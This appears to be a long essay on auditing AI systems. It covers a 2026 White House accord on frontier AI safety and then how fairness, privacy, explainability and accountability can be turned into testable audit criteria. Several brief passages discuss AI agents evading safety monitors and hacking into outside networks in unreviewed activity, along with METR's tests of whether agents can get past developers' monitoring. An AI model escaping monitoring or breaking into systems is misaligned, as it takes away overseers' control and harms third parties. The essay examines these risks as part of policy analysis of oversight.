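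METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic despite criticising the company. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used AI, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing. Three months later, Anthropic let METR's staff in for eleven weeks. That speaks well of both organisations, but no law required Anthropic to give METR access.

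### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The government's December list names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

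webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the short text, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits". It gave no dates. The companies agreed on those at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

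| Layer | What each company promised | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Empower a team to make sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
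| Outside auditor | Partner with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Unlike New York City's hiring law and the EU's platform audits, the accord covers models during training as well as after release. It also separates the people who run the controls from those who check them, and both from the directors who receive the reports. Banks and other large companies separate these roles in a similar way.

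But the accord is voluntary. Its supporters call it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". Duball describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### What "operating as intended" leaves open

The outside auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The developer decides what these controls are intended to do. If it sets up software to review 5% of what its AI agents do, and the software reviews that 5%, then the software is operating as intended, even if an agent breaks into another company's network in the unreviewed 95%.

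The minimum standards due in January could help, but they are internal and due a month after the companies must hire their auditors. A company could therefore sign an audit contract before deciding what the auditor will measure. AstraZeneca also wrote the rules for its own audit, but it finished them beforehand.

The accord does not specify an audit method. An auditor could test the controls directly, as METR did when it attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents, to see whether an agent could get past them. An auditor could also satisfy the accord's wording with a less demanding check based on interviews and a review of documents.

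Other important matters are also undefined:

- **Who qualifies.** The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator" but sets no qualifications for either.
- **Independence.** The text requires an "independent" auditor without defining the word. A consultancy that helped design a company's controls in December could audit them in February, which the EU's rules for platform audits would forbid.
- **The end of the audit.** A company must hire its auditor by 31 December, but nothing fixes when the auditor must finish.
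- **Publication.** The auditor reports to the board committee. The accord promises the public "confidence" but sets out no duty to show it the findings.

The December list of deadlines does not name any auditors either. The choice of auditor matters because an accounting firm, a certifier and a research group such as METR would probably do quite different work under the same wording in the accord.

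The most awkward omission may be the end date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's findings as a sign that AI could be largely improving itself in less than a year if the current acceleration continues. Even at today's pace, an audit that began in January and finished in the autumn would describe models that the company had probably replaced.

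### Positions on the accord

The administration presents the lack of rules as a choice. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms less kindly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." One argument for the administration's approach is speed. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 and saw the first platform audits in late 2024, while the six American companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing.

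The companies say they want public trust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg emphasised the layers of auditing and the need for people to be confident that the technology works as intended. Some had also asked for more than audits. In September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and his first concern was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. The accord asks companies to monitor their models' capabilities but does not require them to slow down.

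In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The more detailed criticism has come from people who sell audits. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, the firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods, and an independent check on the quality of assessors' work.

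Desai also argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms are qualified to do everything an audit requires. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine governance and evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that they could combine their expertise in consortia. For example, METR could test whether an agent can escape monitoring, and an accounting firm could check what managers did about the alerts.

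In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN likewise asks for rules, partly so that careless competitors cannot undercut auditors who do the work properly. Both firms have a commercial interest in such rules, since requiring accreditation would favour companies that already have it. It could also shut out small research groups. Still, the auditors at BABL AI had described the same undercutting in the market for hiring audits. The AVERI proposal also calls for accreditation and oversight, and many of its authors do not sell audits.

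Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and knows how such rules work. He used to lead the SEC, which supervises the board that inspects auditors of public companies.

### Fairness, privacy and other omissions

The dangers listed in the accord are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. All of these fall under avoiding harm, one of the values in the published AI principles. The list omits fairness and privacy, which are also common in those principles. The accord's wording is "areas like" these, so a company could add others, but it isn't obliged to.

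Suppose an employer uses a frontier model to rank job applicants, and the model ranks Black applicants below equally qualified white ones. An auditor could still truthfully report that the developer's controls against hacking and chemical weapons were operating as intended. Under the AVERI proposal, the auditor might treat the biased ranking as unintended behaviour that harms third parties. But the proposal's summary does not mention discrimination, so that would depend largely on who planned the audit.

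*Frontier AI Auditing* covers privacy slightly better, since it includes the theft of users' data among its security risks. But an auditor who looked only for theft would not ask whether the developer should have collected the data, which was the objection to IBM's use of people's Flickr photos. The proposal also covers addiction and self-harm, which the accord does not mention.

Auditors of leading AI developers have some reason to leave subjects such as hiring bias to others. An expert on biological weapons is unlikely to be an expert on hiring, and an auditor who covers too many subjects may examine them poorly. An attack that killed thousands of people would also do much more harm than a biased ranking of job applicants. However, other audits do not fully cover these subjects. New York City's audits cover only race and sex, and the EU's duties for hiring systems do not apply yet.

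Desai warns that if an audit's scope excludes major risks, customers could mistake a favourable result for an endorsement of the whole system. An employer who reads that an independent auditor has approved a developer's safety controls could assume that somebody had checked the model for bias. The developer could prevent this by publishing the auditor's conclusion alongside a list of the harms the auditor did not examine.

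## Which principles an auditor can test

The White House accord does not mention bias, but an auditor checking a frontier model for it would first have to decide what counts as bias. Every ethical principle requires several such decisions before anyone can reach a verdict, and each of them can leave out part of the principle.

### From principle to verdict

Suppose a city uses software to flag benefit claims that may contain errors, and its staff investigate some of the flagged claims. The city has promised to treat claimants fairly, and an auditor could test that promise.

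| Step | Example | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The city treats claimants fairly | Nothing yet |
| Interpretation | People with correct claims run the same risk of suspicion, whatever their group | Other meanings of fairness, such as polite treatment or a right to appeal |
| Criterion | Last year, the software flagged correct claims from each group about equally often | What staff did with the flags, and what happened in other years |
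| Measure | The false-positive rate, which is the share of correct claims that the software flagged | Claims that nobody checked |
| Threshold | The groups' rates differ by no more than 5 percentage points | Any harm from smaller gaps |
| Verdict | Met or not met | The size of the gap, and the reasons for the earlier choices |

Strictly speaking, the criterion is testable only once someone has supplied the measure and the threshold.

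People disagree about what the principles mean. *From What to How* (2019), a review of methods for putting AI ethics into practice, notes that published sets of principles use slightly different terms, which makes it hard to guarantee that they mean the same thing. In *Ethics-based AI auditing*, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024) reviewed 93 academic studies and found the same problem among researchers. Some define accountability as being answerable for a system and its effects, while others define it as reporting how well the system works for different groups and trying to close the gaps. An auditor using the first definition would look for a responsible manager, and one using the second would look for error rates.

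The criterion in the example covers the software but not the staff. That could be a serious omission, since in the Dutch student-grant checks the staff's selections added more to the disparity than the algorithm did. The false-positive rate is also hard to calculate, because the auditor must know how many unflagged claims were correct, and investigators have little reason to check those. The city would have to investigate some claims at random.

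A fixed threshold can mislead whether groups are small or large. In a small group, as in New York City's bias audits, a single decision could change the result. But if two groups each submitted 100,000 correct claims, and the software flagged 10% of one group's and 14% of the other's, the city would pass. That gap would be too large to be due to chance, and it would mean 4,000 more needless flags for one group.

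*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests that adapt to the size of each group. The auditor can then report when a group is so small that the data cannot support a conclusion. This would prevent some false alarms, but someone must still decide how large a real gap the city may accept.

### When two measures of fairness conflict

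The auditor could instead have measured precision, the share of flagged claims that contain errors. Equal precision also sounds fair, because a flagged claim is then equally likely to contain an error whichever group it comes from. But if errors are more common in one group, the software usually cannot equalize both precision and false-positive rates without missing a larger share of one group's errors.

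Suppose two groups submit 1,000 claims each. Half of group A's claims contain errors, compared with a fifth of group B's. In both groups, the software has a precision of 0.7 and misses 30% of the errors.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 500 | 200 |
| Correct claims | 500 | 800 |
| Errors the software flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Correct claims the software flagged | 150 | 60 |
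| Precision | 350/500 = 70% | 140/200 = 70% |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

A person in group A with a correct claim is four times as likely to come under suspicion as one in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova gives the general relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If *p* is the share of a group's claims that contain errors (its base rate), *v* is the precision and *m* is the share of errors missed, then

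false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*).

For group A this is 1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.30, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.075. Since *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, the whole difference comes from the base rates.

The city could lower group A's rate to 7.5% by flagging fewer of its claims, but at the same precision the software would catch only 17.5% of that group's errors instead of 70%. The city could also raise group B's rate to 30%. The software would then flag 240 correct claims from group B instead of 60, and if it caught no more errors, its precision for that group would fall to 37%. The conflict disappears only if both groups have the same base rate or the software never flags a correct claim.

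This arithmetic explains much of the dispute over COMPAS, the score that ProPublica criticised and its vendor defended. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a score with equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica found it was almost twice as high, so the base rates account for a large part of the gap but not all of it. The base rates may also be biased, because ProPublica counted new charges as reoffending. If police were quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, an auditor could not discover this from the formula.

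Testing cannot settle whether the city should equalise precision or false-positive rates. Someone with a correct claim has reason to care about the false-positive rate, because it is her chance of being flagged. An official who has to justify each investigation has reason to care about precision. The choice also depends on what a flag leads to. A letter asking for a missing payslip does little harm to an honest claimant, but a suspended payment could leave her unable to pay the rent.

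### Which values researchers study

Fairness gets far more attention than other values in research on audits, even though it is hard to define. Laine and colleagues counted how many of their 93 studies discussed each of the eleven values that Jobin and colleagues had found in 84 published guidelines.

| Value | Share of guidelines | Share of audit studies |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 58% |
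| Justice and fairness | 81% | 89% |
| Non-maleficence | 71% | 44% |
| Responsibility | 71% | 42% |
| Privacy | 56% | 27% |
| Beneficence | 49% | 22% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 40% | 14% |
| Trust | 33% | 24% |
| Sustainability | 17% | 0% |
| Dignity | 15% | 0% |
| Solidarity | 7% | 0% |

Fairness is the only value more common in the audit studies than in the guidelines, though the comparison is rough because both teams counted mentions and the audit studies date from before March 2022. Laine and colleagues suggest that researchers concentrate on bias because they can express it in formulas and look for a technical remedy.

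Difficulty of measurement cannot fully explain why researchers have ignored sustainability, which is easier to measure than fairness in at least one respect. An auditor could read the electricity meter at a data centre. Researchers may have ignored sustainability because the best-known AI scandals concerned discrimination, or because they saw it as a matter for environmental auditors.

Laine and colleagues also sorted 31 definitions of fairness, bias, transparency and accountability by whether they were mainly social or technical, and whether they concerned a process or its outcome. The table gives a question about the city's software for each kind of definition, with the number of definitions in brackets.

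| | Social | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Did the developers consider how different groups live and work? (14) | Did they train the model on faulty data? (8) |
| Outcome | Do needless investigations harm people who are already disadvantaged? (7) | Do the groups' false-positive rates differ? (2) |

Many definitions could fit more than one category, so the exact counts matter little. The categories are more useful for seeing what an audit left out. AstraZeneca's auditors examined processes and New York City's bias audits measure technical outcomes, so neither could establish whether the AI made anyone worse off.

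### Five principles besides fairness

Auditors can test some part of most principles. The table gives a possible check for each of five.

| Principle | A check | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Compare the data an organisation holds with its stated purposes | Whether it follows its own rules | Whether those purposes are acceptable |
| Explainability | Generate reasons for a sample of decisions | Which information affected the result | Whether the reasons are good ones |
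| Accountability | Look for a responsible person and records of their work | Who should answer for a failure | Whether they will face any consequences |
| Beneficence | Compare a product's results with its advertised benefits | Whether it works for the buyer | Whether other people gain or lose |
| Autonomy | Change users' settings and see what happens | Whether the controls work | Whether people understand and use them |

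Auditors can also test privacy more directly, by trying to extract personal information from a model. If they extract none, they have shown only that the model resisted the attacks they tried. Secure storage would also not have answered the objection to IBM's use of people's Flickr photos, which was that the people pictured had not consented.

Privacy can also make fairness harder to test, because the auditor may need to know people's race or health, as the audit of the Dutch student grants showed.

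SHAP, a popular explainability tool, estimates how much each piece of information raised or lowered a model's score for one person. Suppose the average claimant's risk score is 40 and one woman's is 65. SHAP might attribute 15 of the extra points to a recent move and 12 to part-time work, and subtract 2 for her age. She then knows why the software flagged her, but not whether a recent move is a good reason for suspicion or a proxy for being a migrant.

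Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, surveyed 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 practitioners. Among the tools for analysing a model's performance, SHAP was the most popular on the software site GitHub. But they cite research arguing that SHAP's method is easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure was just or for helping someone challenge a decision.

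Ferrara describes how to test for unequal treatment using such explanations. The auditor trains a second model to predict a person's group from the explanations alone. If it predicts better than chance, the original model's explanations differ between groups, even if the groups' results are the same. For example, the software might penalise migrants for moving often and favour them for some other trait, and the two effects cancel out.

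This could reveal bias that comparing outcomes would miss. However, the second model might also succeed if migrants moved more often and the software applied the same rule to everyone. Ferrara counts such indirect dependence as unequal treatment. Whether it is unfair depends on whether moving often is a legitimate reason to investigate someone, and the auditor still has to get the answer to that from somewhere else.

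To test accountability, an auditor can check whether the responsible person that Lam and colleagues require has carried out defined duties. But one definition that Laine and colleagues collected has three elements: responsibility for a decision, willingness to explain it to someone entitled to an explanation, and the possibility of a sanction. Lam and colleagues' criteria cover the first fairly well, but an employer could meet them even if a rejected job applicant had no right to an explanation and the responsible manager faced no possible sanction.

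Laine and colleagues describe beneficence as a general goal of auditing rather than something auditors test directly. Auditors can at least check whether a product does what its vendor says, as Richard Landers did when he reviewed HireVue's evidence that its scores predicted job performance. Such evidence concerns the benefit to employers, but it doesn't show whether applicants also benefited or whether a cheaper method would have worked as well.

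The review similarly treats autonomy as an underlying value, not a criterion. EY's test of YouTube's recommendation settings was relevant to autonomy, but a working setting does little for people who never find it. Autonomy also matters for staff who are supposed to make the final decision. If they overrule the software in only 1 case in 1,000, the software may be excellent, or they may be approving whatever it recommends. An auditor could find out which by slipping some obviously wrong recommendations into a trial and counting how many the staff catch.

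### What different kinds of access reveal

The checks an auditor can run depend on what the company will show. Cen and Alur compare the options in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

| Access to | What an auditor can learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether some groups are under-represented, and where the data came from | The same data can produce models that behave very differently |
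| Training procedure | What the developer designed the model to achieve | The result also depends on the data and other choices |
| The model's structure, without its learned values | What information goes in, and how the parts fit together | Models with the same structure can behave differently |
| The finished model, through queries | How the system responds to inputs the auditor chooses | The developer's reasons and intentions remain hidden |

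Some researchers conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, which is the ability to query the finished model. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. This testing produces evidence about the product people will use, protects most trade secrets, and lets an auditor repeat the same test after the developer changes the model's internal design.

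Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries are often not enough. Around 2017, Facebook's post-ranking system gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the training procedure could have asked the company to justify the weights much earlier. With queries alone, the auditor might have noticed that posts that drew angry reactions ranked highly but would have had to guess why.

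Black-box access is best for testing technical outcomes, such as whether error rates differ between groups. It provides little evidence about accountability or whether the developer had permission to use people's data. An auditor needs documents and interviews to assess those, and the company can prepare both in advance.

An auditor with good access must still decide how much evidence is enough. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, which must start by presuming either that the system meets the requirement or that it does not. Suppose the auditor presumes that a hiring tool is fair, and the employer supplies records of 10 men and 10 women, of whom 6 men and 3 women advanced. Women advanced at half the men's rate, but a gap that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The auditor could not conclude that the tool was biased, so the employer would have benefited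 from sharing so little data.

If the auditor presumed that the tool was unfair until evidence showed otherwise, the employer would have a reason to share more. But that presumption would also burden honest employers with few applicants. New York City's rules call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not specify which presumption to use. As Cen and Alur point out, a test can provide significant evidence against its starting presumption but never for it. An auditor who presumes fairness and finds no significant gap has therefore not shown that the tool is fair.

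### What auditors' tools leave out

Ojewale and colleagues had collected 390 AI audit tools by September 2023, counting documents as well as software. Most were in English, and most came from Western organisations. About 184 helped auditors choose or manage standards, and 116 measured a system's performance. But 75 of the tools for standards were statements of principles or similar documents, so an auditor looking for help with a vague principle would often have found more vague principles.

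Far fewer tools supported other parts of an audit. About 43 helped auditors discover possible harms, 13 helped people campaign for a remedy, 6 helped affected people take part in setting standards, and 2 helped auditors communicate their results. Auditors also wanted tools for cleaning data but found none made for audits. One government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant.

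The practitioners complained that existing standards were too vague and that many focused too narrowly on fairness. "What are we auditing for?" asked one auditor from a civil-society group. Better software could save auditors time on data and calculations, but someone would still have to tell them which result was acceptable.

Some practitioners also distrusted access that companies control. A journalist called inside access a potential "trap", because the company decides what the auditor sees, and preferred to study a system's outputs from outside. That is reasonable for a journalist who wants to show what a system does to people, but it would not have revealed the weights in Facebook's ranking system.

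### The dispute over auditing ethics

Mittelstadt warned against celebrating agreement on principles that hide "deep political and normative disagreement". In *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), Luke Munn went further and called the principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. The benefit-claims example supports part of this criticism, because two auditors could use the same figures and reach opposite conclusions about whether the city had been fair.

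People who disagree about what fairness requires can still agree that some results are unfair. Few would defend the gaps in accuracy that Gender Shades found, for example. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* makes use of this agreement by having auditors look for ways a system could fail to meet a principle. Munn also recommended paying more attention to auditing. Disagreement about fairness is therefore a good reason not to use the principle alone as an audit criterion, but a weaker reason not to audit at all.

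Mökander and Floridi accept that audits cannot settle moral disagreements. They think an audit should make an organisation's values visible and ensure that someone asks the right questions, so that the organisation's decisions are at least "publicly defensible". In the city's case, officials might have to state in writing that they chose equal precision and accepted four times the risk of suspicion for honest people in group A, and they might well change their minds when they saw that statement.

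This is a real benefit, but a decision cannot be publicly defensible if the public never learns of it, as with AstraZeneca's unpublished audit. Mökander and Floridi themselves warn that audits may reinforce existing power structures. A company that chooses the principles, takes part in the discussion and keeps the report private has little reason to reach a conclusion it dislikes. Holznagel's 2025 proposal that platform auditors publish their own interpretations of the law would better fit Mökander and Floridi's aim.

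Lam and colleagues put more trust in precise criteria. They cite an international assurance standard under which criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The city's limit of 5 percentage points is easy to understand, and an auditor with good data could apply it reliably. But someone who cared more about equal precision would say that it was not neutral or complete. Precise wording makes auditors more consistent, but the people who write the criteria then have to deal with the disagreement. Lam and colleagues worry that companies could capture the process of writing them.

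The impossible ratios that Gerchick and colleagues reported in 2025 from New York City's bias audits support a modest version of this position. The researchers could recognise the mistakes because the rules specified a formula, although the formula had not prevented them. Lam and colleagues concede that criteria based on a narrow law can become a checklist that misses the law's purpose. A company can also learn more from detailed criteria about how to pass without improving anything else.

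Others want the people affected by a system to help set the criteria. Practitioners told Ojewale and colleagues that these people can point out harms that auditors would miss, and ORCAA's discussions about HireVue's software support this. Affected people also have a stronger claim than a vendor or consultant to decide which risks they should bear. But the practitioners warned that companies can use participation for show or expect people to contribute without fair pay.

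Participation would work best in the city's case if the auditor first calculated how each measure of fairness would affect claimants. Honest people in group A would probably want equal false-positive rates. People in group B would have good reason to object if the city achieved this by flagging 180 more of their correct claims. The city would then need a way to settle the disagreement, and if it held a vote, the larger group could outvote the smaller one.
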